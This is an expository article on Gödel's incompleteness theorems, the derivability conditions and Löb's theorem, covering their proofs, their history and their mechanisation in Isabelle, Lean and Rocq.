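# Löb's theorem, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and provability logic

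## Formal theories, coded proofs and self-referring sentences

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two incompleteness theorems about the limits of proof in formal axiomatic theories. The first is that any consistent theory of this kind that contains a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentence neither proved nor refuted. The second is that no such theory proves the sentence that expresses its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is the more general result that such a theory proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it proves A. Provability logic grew out of these results and studies the laws of the operator "it is provable that". It is a branch of modal logic, the study of operators such as "it is necessary that".

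In 1921 David Hilbert proposed a programme to put all of mathematics into axiomatic systems and then demonstrate by elementary means that no contradiction follows from the axioms. Gödel set out to contribute to it, as Zach recounts in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*. While doing so, he noticed that the language of arithmetic can define provability for its own sentences but not truth. Truth and provability therefore differ, so a system that proves only truths cannot prove all of them. He announced the first incompleteness theorem at Königsberg in September 1930. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, soon sent him a sketch of the second, which Gödel had by then also found.

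### Theories of arithmetic

A formal theory consists of a language, axioms in that language and rules of inference. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. (An algorithm that only lists the axioms is enough, because any such theory has an equivalent set of axioms that an algorithm can check.) A proof is a finite list of formulas, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a rule. A theorem is the last line of a proof, and "T ⊢ A" means that A is a theorem of T.

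The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, successor (S, "plus one"), addition and multiplication, besides the usual logical vocabulary. The numeral for a number n, which one writes n̄, is a 0 with n copies of S in front of it. Peano arithmetic, or PA, has these axioms, for all x and y:

- Sx ≠ 0, and Sx = Sy → x = y
- x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0, and x × Sy = (x × y) + x
- induction: A(0) ∧ ∀x(A(x) → A(Sx)) → ∀xA(x), for every formula A(x)

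Induction is a scheme with infinitely many instances, but a program can easily recognise them. Replacing it with the axiom that every number except 0 is a successor gives Robinson arithmetic, or Q. *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* (Heck 2022) gives an example of the difference. Q proves 0 + n̄ = n̄ for each n, but it does not prove ∀x(0 + x = x). PA proves it by induction, since 0 + 0 = 0 is an axiom instance and, if 0 + x = x, then 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx. The difference between proving every case and proving the generalisation comes up again at each important point below.

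From here on, T is the theory under discussion: consistent, with axioms that an algorithm can list, and extending PA.

### True, provable, consistent, Σ1-sound

An arithmetical sentence is true if it holds in the standard model, which consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with the usual operations. Truth in this sense does not depend on axioms, whereas provability is always relative to a particular theory. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Since everything follows from a contradiction, and T proves 0 ≠ 1, T is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. A theory is complete if, for every sentence A of its language, it proves A or proves ¬A.

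A quantifier is bounded if it ranges only over the numbers below some given number. A program can settle a sentence with only bounded quantifiers by checking finitely many cases. A Σ1 sentence puts unbounded "there is" quantifiers in front of a formula with only bounded quantifiers, so it is equivalent to the claim that some number passes a finite mechanical check. Even Q proves every true Σ1 sentence, because the check on a number that passes can be carried out inside Q. Some theories also prove false Σ1 sentences. A theory is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true. This property is stronger than consistency but weaker than the truth of all the theory's theorems.

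Every Σ1-sound theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including 0 = 1. But a consistent theory need not be Σ1-sound. Heck's example is Q with the extra axiom ∃x(x = Sx), which is a false Σ1 sentence. This theory is consistent because it has a model. Add one new object c to the ordinary numbers, and let c be its own successor. Let any sum or product involving c equal c, except that multiplying by 0 still gives 0. All the axioms hold in this structure. PA proves by induction that no number is its own successor, but consistent extensions of PA can also prove false Σ1 sentences.

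### Gödel numbering

For arithmetic to speak of proofs, formulas need numbers. Heck's coding assigns a hexadecimal digit to each of fifteen symbols (a to f are the digits for ten to fifteen, and the prime makes further variables x′, x″ out of x):

| Kind of symbol | Digits |
|---|---|
| Parentheses | ( is 1, ) is 2 |
| Quantifiers | ∃ is 3, ∀ is 4 |
| Connectives | ∨ is 5, ∧ is 6, → is 7, ¬ is 8 |
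| Variables | x is 9, ′ is a |
| Arithmetic | 0 is b, S is c, + is d, × is e, = is f |

One then reads a formula as a hexadecimal numeral. The formula 0 = 0 becomes bfb, which is 11 × 256 + 15 × 16 + 11 = 3067. The digit 0 stands for no symbol, so it can separate the lines of a proof. The two-line proof of 0 = 0 from ∀x(x = x) has the code 4919f920bfb, or 5,023,493,917,691 in decimal.

Operations on formulas now correspond to operations on numbers. Putting 0 = 0 in parentheses changes its code from bfb to 1bfb2, which in decimal is 16⁴ + 16 × 3067 + 2 = 114,610. Gödel's own scheme was more roundabout, turning a string whose symbols have the codes n₁, n₂, n₃, … into the product 2^n₁ · 3^n₂ · 5^n₃ · …. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, finds it hard to explain why the prime-number scheme has survived when the positional one is so much simpler. The choice of scheme makes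 no difference to the theorems, so long as coding and decoding are both mechanical. The notation ⌜A⌝ stands for the numeral of the code of A.

### From checking a proof to searching for one

For every decidable relation R, there is a formula that represents it in Q. This means that if R holds of given numbers, Q proves the corresponding instance of the formula, and if R fails, Q proves the negation of that instance. Oberhoff proves the corresponding result for computable functions by building them all from a few simple ones (such as adding one, addition, multiplication and a test for equality) using composition and the search for a least solution. The search step needs more care because Q must also prove that no smaller number is a solution. Q can do this because, for each n, it proves that the only numbers below n̄ are 0, 1 and so on up to n − 1.

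Consider now the relation "p codes a T-proof of the formula with code x". To check it, decode p into lines. See whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, then compare the last line with x. This always ends with a yes or a no, so some formula Prf(p, x) represents the relation in T. The provability predicate adds one quantifier:

Prov(x) is the formula ∃p Prf(p, x).

Prov(A) is short for Prov(⌜A⌝). It is a Σ1 sentence with a single unbounded quantifier. If A has a proof, a program that tries p = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find it. If A has none, the program runs forever without establishing that. The same distinction appears in Gödel's paper. The first 45 of his 46 definitions of functions and relations are what logicians now call primitive recursive, roughly those that a program can compute with loops whose length is set in advance. Number 45 is "x is a proof of y".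 Number 46, "x is provable", is not primitive recursive, because it involves an unlimited search.

The same asymmetry holds for what T can prove. If T ⊢ A, then some number p codes the proof, so T ⊢ Prf(p̄, ⌜A⌝) and therefore T ⊢ Prov(A). This is the first of the three derivability conditions used to prove the second incompleteness theorem. If A is not a theorem, T proves ¬Prf(n̄, ⌜A⌝) for each n separately, but it does not follow that T proves ¬Prov(A), which is a single claim about all numbers.

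### The diagonal lemma

The remaining ingredient is self-reference, which the diagonal lemma provides. By this lemma, for every formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). Such a D is a fixed point of A(x). Gödel used a construction of this kind in 1931, but Rudolf Carnap first isolated the lemma in 1934, according to *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023).

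Heck approaches the proof through English, taking a phrase with a gap x and filling the gap with a quotation of the phrase itself. Doing this to "x contains the word 'the'" gives a true sentence about that phrase. Doing it to "the result of filling x with its own quotation is strange" gives a sentence whose subject describes a string of words, and that string is the whole sentence.

The formal proof, which follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, uses numerals instead of quotations. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the formula obtained by substituting the numeral n̄ for the free variable in the formula with code m. This function is computable, so some formula S(x, y, z) represents "sub(x, y) = z" in T.

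1. Given A(x), let B(x) be the formula ∃y[A(y) ∧ S(x, x, y)]. Informally: A holds of the code that results from putting x into formula number x.
2. B(x) has a code. Call it k.
3. Let D be the sentence B(k̄), that is, ∃y[A(y) ∧ S(k̄, k̄, y)], and let m be the code of D.
4. D came from putting k̄ into the formula with code k. Hence sub(k, k) = m, and since S represents the function, T ⊢ ∀y[S(k̄, k̄, y) ↔ y = m̄].
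5. Substituting this into D gives T ⊢ D ↔ ∃y[A(y) ∧ y = m̄], which simplifies to T ⊢ D ↔ A(m̄). As m̄ is ⌜D⌝, this is the lemma.

The argument is not circular, because the code k is fixed before D is constructed, and D contains k̄, not its own code. Such a formula can be written out in full. George Boolos told Heck that one of his graduate students once did this for the formula that plays the part of S in Heck's version, and it took about six pages. The lemma delivers only a provable equivalence. D and A(⌜D⌝) are different sentences that T proves to have the same truth value, so reading D as "I have property A" is a convenience.

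### The Gödel sentence and the first incompleteness theorem

Apply the lemma to ¬Prov(x). The result is the Gödel sentence G of T, with

T ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(G).

The first incompleteness theorem now follows quickly. Suppose T ⊢ G. Then T ⊢ Prov(G), as above, but the equivalence gives T ⊢ ¬Prov(G), so T is inconsistent. Hence a consistent T does not prove G. Suppose instead that T ⊢ ¬G. By the equivalence, T ⊢ Prov(G). Since Prov(G) is a Σ1 sentence, it is true if T is Σ1-sound. Then a T-proof of G exists, and T proves both G and ¬G. Hence a Σ1-sound T does not prove ¬G either.

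The proof that G is unprovable needed only consistency, while the proof that G is irrefutable used Σ1-soundness. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, divide the theorem the same way in their proof for the Lean 4 proof checker. To show that G is irrefutable, they assume that T ⊢ Prov(A) implies T ⊢ A, a purely syntactic substitute for Σ1-soundness. Gödel assumed something stronger, ω-consistency, which means that there is no formula A(x) for which the theory proves ∃xA(x) and also proves ¬A(n̄) for every n. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser weakened the hypothesis to plain consistency by using a different sentence.

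Heck's notes also contain a proof of incompleteness that assumes only that T is consistent. Suppose an algorithm could decide which sentences are theorems of T. Some formula Thm(x) would then represent the set of theorems, and the diagonal lemma would supply a sentence H with T ⊢ H ↔ ¬Thm(⌜H⌝). If H is a theorem, T proves Thm(⌜H⌝) and therefore ¬H. If H is not a theorem, T proves ¬Thm(⌜H⌝) and therefore H. Both cases are impossible if T is consistent, so no such algorithm exists. But if T were complete, an algorithm could decide whether A is a theorem by going through all proofs in order until it found a proof of A or of ¬A. So T is incomplete, though this argument does not identify an undecided sentence.

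If T is consistent, then G is true. T does not prove G, so ¬Prov(G) is true, and the equivalence between G and ¬Prov(G) is also true because its proof needs only elementary facts about one computation, which Q already proves. The theory T + G proves G trivially, but it has a new Gödel sentence. A theory can avoid this incompleteness only if it cannot represent its own proofs in this way. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so, more surprisingly, is the first-order theory of the real numbers with both operations.

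### Proofs with no ordinary code

Since T does not prove G, the theory T + ¬G is consistent. By Gödel's earlier completeness theorem for first-order logic, which is unrelated to the completeness of theories, every consistent theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. In any model of T + ¬G, the sentence ∃p Prf(p, ⌜G⌝) holds, so some element p satisfies Prf(p, ⌜G⌝). That element is not an ordinary number, because T proves ¬Prf(n̄, ⌜G⌝) for every ordinary number n, so it must lie above all of them. Models of this kind are called non-standard. They begin with a copy of the ordinary numbers and continue with "infinite" elements that no numeral names, and they still satisfy every axiom of T, including induction.

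Con(T) is the standard consistency statement, ¬Prov(0=1). The second incompleteness theorem will show that T does not prove Con(T), so T + ¬Con(T) has a model, and in that model some element satisfies the formula for "p codes a proof of 0 = 1". This element codes no actual finite list of formulas, so it does not give a contradiction in T. T + ¬Con(T), the counterpart of Q with Caesar, is therefore a consistent extension of PA that proves a false Σ1 sentence, ¬Con(T).

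This theory, U, also complicates the usual reading of G as "I am unprovable". U proves that 0 = 1 has a proof in T, and hence that it has one in U. So U refutes both "0 = 1 is not provable in U" and 0 = 1 itself. Any two sentences that U refutes are equivalent in U, so 0 = 1 is by definition a fixed point of "not provable in U". It is unprovable in U, but it is false. An unprovable fixed point of this kind is true if it really is equivalent to its own unprovability. The construction of G guarantees that equivalence, whereas a proof of the equivalence in U does not.

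T can now express that whatever follows from its theorems is also a theorem, that a certain sentence is true if provable, and that 0 = 1 has no proof. These statements all seem equally obvious to someone who trusts T. Which statements about its own Prov does T prove?

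## Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and the derivability conditions

T proves enough about its own Prov for the second incompleteness theorem to follow in a few lines. Three facts suffice, which logicians call the derivability conditions. From here on, □A is short for Prov(A) and ⊥ for 0 = 1, so Con(T) is ¬□⊥. For all sentences A and B:

- **D1:** if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable.
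- **D2:** T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). T proves that its theorems are closed under modus ponens, the rule that leads from A → B and A to B.
- **D3:** T ⊢ □A → □□A. T proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

D1 holds because an actual proof of A has a code p, and T can carry out the check on that one number.

For D2, suppose that p codes a proof of A → B and q codes a proof of A. The lines of the first proof, followed by the lines of the second, followed by B, form a proof of B. T has to prove that this works for all p and q, so it needs general facts about joining lists. In the hexadecimal coding, joining two lists means multiplying one code by a power of 16 and adding the other. T must therefore define powers and prove their basic properties by induction, which is tedious but not difficult in principle.

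D3 does not follow from D1, although the two look similar. D1 concerns actual theorems, and for each of them T only has to verify a calculation with a particular number. D3 is an implication that T must prove whether or not A is a theorem. Inside T, the assumption □A gives some p with Prf(p, ⌜A⌝) but does not determine which number p is. (In a non-standard model, p may have no numeral.) T therefore cannot verify Prf(p, ⌜A⌝) by direct calculation. It needs a general argument that whenever such a calculation succeeds, there is a proof that it succeeds.

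### How T proves that true Σ1 sentences are provable

Formalized Σ1-completeness is the general result that T ⊢ S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S. Since □A is a Σ1 sentence, D3 is the case where S is □A. The restriction to Σ1 sentences is needed because the result fails for the Gödel sentence G when T is Σ1-sound. T proves G → ¬□G, so if it also proved G → □G, it would refute G, which a Σ1-sound theory does not do.

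Seen from outside T, a true Σ1 sentence is provable because one can find a number that passes the check and then write the check out as a proof. To reproduce this inside T, one argues by induction on the structure of S, and here a difficulty arises at once. If S is ∃xφ(x), its part φ(x) is not a sentence, so a claim about sentences does not apply to it. The claim has to cover formulas with free variables. But □φ(x) would concern the formula with the letter x in it, not the number x. Logicians therefore write □φ(ẋ) for "the sentence that results from putting the numeral of x into φ is provable". When x is 2, □(ẋ = ẋ) is the claim that SS0 = SS0 is provable. The statement to prove is now that, for every Σ1 formula φ(x),

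T ⊢ ∀x(φ(x) → □φ(ẋ)).

Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, gives a compact proof, improving on one from lecture notes by Wilfried Buchholz. It uses one rule throughout, here called R:

if T ⊢ ∀x(φ(x) → ψ(x)), then T ⊢ ∀x(□φ(ẋ) → □ψ(ẋ)).

For the standard Prov, R follows from versions of D1 and D2 that contain numerals. T can prove these versions because adding a step or two to a proof of a generalisation gives a proof of any instance. The argument then starts with equations and proceeds to more complex formulas.

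1. *Equality.* Since ∀z(z = z) is a theorem, T proves □(ż = ż) for all z. If z = x, then z and x have the same numeral, so □(ż = ẋ).
2. *Addition.* T proves by induction on y that, for all x, if z = x + y then □(ż = ẋ + ẏ). For y = 0 the assumption is that z = x, so step 1 gives □(ż = ẋ) and R turns this into □(ż = ẋ + 0). Now suppose the claim holds for y, and let z = x + Sy. Then also z = Sx + y, and the claim for y, with Sx in place of x, gives □(ż = Sẋ + ẏ). T proves that Sx + y = x + Sy, so R gives □(ż = ẋ + Sẏ).
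3. *Multiplication.* This takes a similar induction with another one inside it, because x × Sy is x × y + x. For a longer term such as S(x × y), one introduces a new variable for the inner part.
4. *Existential quantifiers.* Suppose T ⊢ φ(x) → □φ(ẋ). Logic alone proves φ(x) → ∃xφ(x), so R gives □φ(ẋ) → □∃xφ(x), and hence φ(x) → □∃xφ(x). As x no longer occurs on the right, T ⊢ ∃xφ(x) → □∃xφ(x).

R also handles disjunctions. Kurahashi carries conjunctions of equations through the inductions, but given D2, one can join the conjuncts afterwards. An inequality t ≠ s is equivalent to the statement that, for some z, t + Sz = s or s + Sz = t.

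That leaves bounded quantifiers. Kurahashi removes them beforehand with the theorem of Matiyasevich, Robinson, Davis and Putnam. By this theorem, PA proves every Σ1 formula equivalent to one that has only existential quantifiers, all at the front. One can also treat "φ(x) for every x below y" directly, by another induction on y inside T, because φ holds of everything below Sy exactly when it holds of everything below y and of y itself.

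The outline is short because it assumes many facts about codes that T must prove. Step 2 requires T to prove that the numeral of Sx is S followed by the numeral of x. R depends on facts about substitution into coded formulas and about the lists that make up proofs. For a single formula, these facts can be checked by calculation, and Σ1-completeness guarantees a proof in T. But they are claims about all codes, and proving them in T usually takes induction. This is why proving D3 is most of the work in a full proof of the second theorem.

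### The proof of the second theorem

The first half of the first incompleteness theorem is a short argument that if T is consistent, T does not prove G. As Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, explains, the second theorem comes from formalizing in T a proof of "if T is consistent, then G". With the derivability conditions, this takes eight lines:

1. T ⊢ G → (□G → ⊥), which is one half of G ↔ ¬□G.
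2. T ⊢ □(G → (□G → ⊥)), from line 1 by D1.
3. T ⊢ □G → □(□G → ⊥), from line 2 by D2.
4. T ⊢ □G → (□□G → □⊥), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. T ⊢ □G → □□G, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □G → □⊥, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, by contraposition.
8. T ⊢ Con(T) → G, from line 7 and the other half of G ↔ ¬□G.

If T ⊢ Con(T), then T ⊢ G by line 8. But a consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T), which is the second incompleteness theorem.

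T also proves the converse of the implication in line 8. Since ⊥ → G is a logical truth, D1 and D2 give T ⊢ □⊥ → □G, so T ⊢ ¬□G → ¬□⊥, that is, T ⊢ G → Con(T). T therefore proves that G is equivalent to Con(T), a sentence without self-reference.

The eight lines also hold for inconsistent theories, and only the last step uses consistency. The rest of the argument requires that an algorithm can list T's axioms, so that Prov is a Σ1 formula, and that T has enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma and the three conditions. PA is more than enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard proofs need something like primitive recursive arithmetic, which lies between Q and PA, whereas Q suffices for the first theorem. The argument does not assume that T's theorems are true. A proof of Con(T) in T would show that T is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory does prove its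 own consistency statement because it proves every sentence.

A consistent theory can refute its own consistency statement, but a Σ1-sound theory cannot. Suppose T is Σ1-sound and T ⊢ ¬Con(T), that is, T ⊢ □⊥. Then the Σ1 sentence □⊥ is true, so T proves 0 = 1, which contradicts its Σ1-soundness. Together with the second theorem, this shows that a Σ1-sound T neither proves nor refutes Con(T). If T is only assumed to be consistent, the theory U = T + ¬Con(T) is also consistent by the second theorem, but U ⊢ ¬Con(U).

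### From a sketch in 1931 to Löb's conditions in 1955

Gödel stated the second theorem in the last section of his 1931 paper and only sketched the proof. He expressed consistency by the formula "there is an unprovable formula", since an inconsistent theory proves every formula. As Zach sets it out, Gödel's argument was the one above without the details. The proof that G is unprovable assumes only that the system is consistent, and this proof can be formalized in the system, so the system proves that its consistency implies G. Gödel gave this argument for a version of the system of *Principia Mathematica* and its extensions. He announced a second paper to extend the result to other systems, which is why the title of the 1931 paper ends in the numeral I. Braithwaite (1962) noted in his introduction to an English translation that the second part had never appeared.

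Logicians accepted the theorem long before anyone published a full proof. Zach reports that John von Neumann and Paul Bernays, Hilbert's collaborator, agreed that Gödel's reasoning was easy to formalize. The theorem immediately affected Hilbert's programme. Wilhelm Ackermann had developed what Hilbert took to be a consistency proof for arithmetic. If the proof were correct and as elementary as Hilbert wanted, it could have been formalized in the system to prove the system's own consistency statement, contradicting the theorem. By January 1931, letters between Gödel, Bernays and von Neumann had made it clear that Ackermann's proof must contain errors, and these soon came to light.

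The first detailed proof came in 1939, in the second volume of Hilbert and Bernays's *Grundlagen der Mathematik*. It rests on three conditions, which in the notation used here, following Kurahashi, are:

- HB1: if T ⊢ A → B, then T ⊢ □A → □B.
- HB2: T ⊢ □¬φ(x) → □¬φ(ẋ). If the formula ¬φ(x), with its variable, is provable, then so is each numerical instance.
- HB3: T ⊢ f(x) = 0 → □(f(ẋ) = 0), for every primitive recursive function f.

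Their route from these conditions to the theorem differs from the eight lines above. Let δ(x) be "x does not code a proof of G", so that G is equivalent to ∀xδ(x). Working in T, suppose that G is false. Then G is provable, and by HB1 and HB2 so is δ(ẋ) for every x. But if G is false, δ(x) must also fail for some x. That x codes a proof of G, which is a fact about a primitive recursive calculation, so by HB3 ¬δ(ẋ) is provable as well. T has now shown that if G is false, some sentence is provable together with its negation. For Hilbert and Bernays, the consistency statement was that no formula is provable together with its negation, so this statement implies G, and T cannot prove it. (Gödel's formula, theirs and Con(T) are equivalent for the standard Prov, though not for every provability predicate.)

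These conditions are awkward to use because two of them involve free variables and numerals, and Hilbert and Bernays stated them for the relation between a proof and the formula it proves, with code numbers throughout. In 1955 Löb kept D1 and D2, which Hilbert and Bernays had already established, and added D3. His three conditions are about sentences only, so arguments that use them can leave out numerals and codes, as in the eight lines. Löb wanted the conditions in order to prove what is now called Löb's theorem, and the second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which A is ⊥. The proof of D3 still requires work with free variables. Solomon Feferman later gave the general principle S → □S for Σ1 sentences, from which D3 follows.

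### Machine-checked proofs

*A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (Paulson 2021) describes the first machine-checked proof of the second incompleteness theorem. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. Natarajan Shankar had already checked the first theorem by machine in 1986. Paulson began the project after a logician suggested to him that nobody had ever proved the second theorem rigorously. When he finished, he sympathised with the logician, since most of the published proofs had substantial gaps.

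Paulson's formal theory is a theory of hereditarily finite sets rather than PA. These are finite sets whose members are also hereditarily finite sets. The theory has a constant for the empty set, an operation that adds one element to a set, and an induction scheme. It and PA can each interpret the other, so they are equally strong. Pairs and lists are easy to define using sets. In arithmetic, the usual codings of lists depend on the Chinese remainder theorem or on unique prime factorisation, and Paulson would have had to derive such facts inside the formal theory, where every proof is far longer than in Isabelle itself.

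But sets made the base case of D3 harder. Step 1 of the arithmetical proof is easy because each number has exactly one numeral. A set has no such standard name, since {0, 1}, for example, can be built by adding either 0 or 1 first. Stanisław Świerczkowski, whose detailed exposition Paulson followed, proposed using an ordering of all the sets to single out one name for each, but the details were complicated and incomplete. Paulson instead used a relation between a set and any of its names. He then had to show that if x ∈ y, the corresponding statement about any names of x and y is provable. He proved this together with the same claim for x ⊆ y, by induction on the combined size of the two sets, in nearly 340 lines.

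The whole development is just under 12,400 lines long, and about 4,600 of those lines belong to the second theorem. More than 2,800 lines show that substitution and other operations on coded syntax behave properly. Almost 150 of these prove that substitution into a term acts separately on its two parts. Paulson worked on the project for about a year alongside teaching, including four months on the second theorem. Misunderstandings took up part of those four months. For example, he misread the words "constant term" in Świerczkowski's proof for weeks.

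Saitou and Noguchi completed a Lean 4 proof of the second incompleteness theorem that stays within arithmetic on 4 September 2024, and published their report in September 2026. They know of no earlier full mechanisation that does this. Russell O'Connor's Coq development took several facts needed for the second theorem as axioms. Saitou and Noguchi's base theory is IΣ1, which has induction only for Σ1 formulas. It is about as strong as primitive recursive arithmetic, so their theorem covers PA and much weaker theories.

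Saitou and Noguchi divided the work into two parts. One part derives the second incompleteness theorem for any predicate that satisfies D1 to D3, in a theory with fixed points, by manipulations like the eight lines above. The other constructs the standard Prov and shows that it satisfies those conditions. Writing formal derivations in IΣ1 by hand would have meant handling a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean, so they reasoned about an arbitrary model of IΣ1 instead. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a sentence that holds in every model of IΣ1 has a proof in IΣ1, so they didn't have to write the proof out.

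Inside such a model they also needed finite sets, which they coded as numbers. A number x is a member of y if digit x in the binary expansion of y is 1, counting from 0 at the right. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so it codes {0, 2, 3}. This coding requires powers of 2, for which the language of arithmetic has no symbol, so they first had to define exponentiation by a formula with only bounded quantifiers and prove its basic properties. They also proved a general theorem on recursive definitions in IΣ1. Given a description of how larger objects arise from smaller ones, the theorem provides a formula that defines all the objects and an induction principle for them. It applies to terms, formulas and proofs.

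One gap remains for theories whose axioms an algorithm can list but perhaps not recognise. For such a theory T, Saitou and Noguchi replace the axioms with an equivalent set that an algorithm can recognise, and show that T does not prove the consistency statement for the new axioms. They have not yet mechanised the proof, inside arithmetic, that the two sets of axioms have the same theorems. The abstract part also derives Löb's theorem from D1–D3, using a different fixed point.

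## Löb's theorem and its proofs

A Gödel sentence is equivalent in T to its own unprovability. The diagonal lemma, applied to Prov(x), gives a sentence H that is equivalent in T to its own provability, so T ⊢ H ↔ □H. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves H.

The argument that settled the Gödel sentence does not settle H, because both cases are consistent. If T proves H, then □H is also a theorem. If T does not prove H, then □H and H are both false. H therefore looks like "this sentence is true", which one can count as true or as false without contradiction. Georg Kreisel observed in 1953 that whether H is provable depends on which formula expresses provability. In 1955 Löb proved that H is a theorem whenever that formula satisfies D1, D2 and D3.

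His proof uses only one half of the equivalence, □H → H, and it works for every sentence with this property, self-referential or not. This is Löb's theorem:

if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

The sentence □A → A, "if A is provable, then A", is called reflection for A. If T proves A, it also proves □A → A, since anything implies a theorem. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only if it proves A.

This is surprising because anyone who trusts T accepts reflection for every sentence. For A = ⊥, reflection is Con(T), so the second incompleteness theorem already shows that T cannot prove it if T is consistent. But Löb's theorem also covers sentences that are not about consistency. For example, PA does not prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true statement of combinatorics, so by Löb's theorem PA does not prove "if PA proves the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, then that theorem holds" either.

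For each number n, T proves the corresponding case of reflection for A, Prf(n̄, ⌜A⌝) → A. If n codes a proof of A, then A is a theorem of T, and if it does not, T refutes Prf(n̄, ⌜A⌝). But reflection for A generalises these cases to ∀p (Prf(p, ⌜A⌝) → A), which T proves only when A is a theorem.

The theorem also gives a method of proof. To prove A in T, it is enough to prove A in T from the extra assumption that A is provable in T.

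### Löb's proof

Suppose that T ⊢ □A → A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence B with T ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A), informally "if this sentence is provable, then A". The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, with every step written out, is as follows.

1. T ⊢ B → (□B → A), one half of the fixed point.
2. T ⊢ □(B → (□B → A)), from line 1 by D1.
3. T ⊢ □B → □(□B → A), from line 2 by D2.
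4. T ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A), from line 3 by D2.
5. T ⊢ □B → □□B, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □B → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □A → A, the hypothesis.
8. T ⊢ □B → A, from lines 6 and 7.
9. T ⊢ B, from line 8 and the other half of the fixed point.
10. T ⊢ □B, from line 9 by D1.
11. T ⊢ A, from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines are the proof of the second incompleteness theorem with A in place of ⊥, which is why *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) treats Löb's theorem as a straightforward extension of it. These lines hold for every sentence A, since the proof does not use the hypothesis until line 7.

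The proof uses nothing about □ except the three conditions and the fixed point, so it also applies to other readings of □. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives the example of knowledge. If an idealised reasoner's knowledge satisfies the same conditions, the reasoner can know "if I know A, then A" only for sentences A that it already knows.

The eleven lines are easy to check by machine once the conditions have been proved. In *Löb's Theorem*, Bailitis (2024) added the theorem to Paulson's Isabelle development in about 100 lines. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) looked for a way to avoid the tedious work of proving the conditions. In Rocq, another proof assistant, one can consistently assume that every function on the numbers is computable, in the sense that some formula represents it in PA. This assumption supplies a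 provability predicate without any coding of proofs, and the first incompleteness theorem follows.

Proving D2 and D3 takes general facts that the assumption does not guarantee. For example, let φ(x, y) be the formula that the assumption supplies for the successor function. PA proves φ(n̄, Sn̄) for each number n, but the assumption does not guarantee that PA proves ∀xφ(x, Sx). The Rocq proof of Löb's theorem therefore takes the derivability conditions as hypotheses.

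### Curry's paradox

Löb's sentence B resembles the sentence in Curry's paradox, named after the logician Haskell Curry. Let C be "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", an example from *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016). Suppose that C is true. Then, as C states, if C is true, Santa Claus exists. We supposed that C is true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is what C states, so C is true, and Santa Claus exists. The same argument, with "does not exist" in place of "exists", proves that he does not exist.

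Here is the argument for an arbitrary sentence A, next to the corresponding steps for provability:

| Step | Truth: C ↔ (True(C) → A) | Provability: B ↔ (□B → A) |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose | True(C) | □B |
| Go from the supposition to the sentence | C, because True(C) → C | Blocked, because T need not prove □B → B |
| Draw the consequence | A | Only □A, by D1, D2 and D3 |
| Drop the supposition | True(C) → A, which is C | □B → □A, and □B → A if T proves □A → A |
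| Conclude | True(C), hence A | □B by D1, hence A |

Any truth predicate has to allow the step from True(C) to C. The other steps are equally basic, so the argument proves every sentence A. A consistent theory that extends PA therefore has no formula True(x) for which it proves True(S) ↔ S for every sentence S. This is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

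For provability, the step from □B to B would require reflection for B. Löb's proof avoids this by deriving □A from □B, then going from □A to A by reflection for A, which is the theorem's hypothesis. Curry's argument, which is paradoxical for truth, thus becomes a valid proof for provability once this premise is added.

### The formalized version

Löb also showed that T proves his theorem about itself:

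T ⊢ □(□A → A) → □A.

In this version, the claim that □A → A is provable is the antecedent of an implication, so T does not have to prove □A → A. The proof uses the same B as before but keeps the antecedent as a condition.

1. T ⊢ □B → □A, which is line 6 of Löb's proof.
2. T ⊢ (□A → A) → (□B → A), from line 1.
3. T ⊢ (□A → A) → B, from line 2 and the fixed point.
4. T ⊢ □(□A → A) → □B, from line 3 by D1 and D2.
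5. T ⊢ □(□A → A) → □A, from lines 4 and 1.

T also proves A → B, because A implies □B → A, and therefore proves □A → □B. So □A and □B are equivalent in T, and B is equivalent to □A → A, a sentence without self-reference. *A proof of inner Löb's theorem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses this kind of substitution to prove the formalized version of the theorem.

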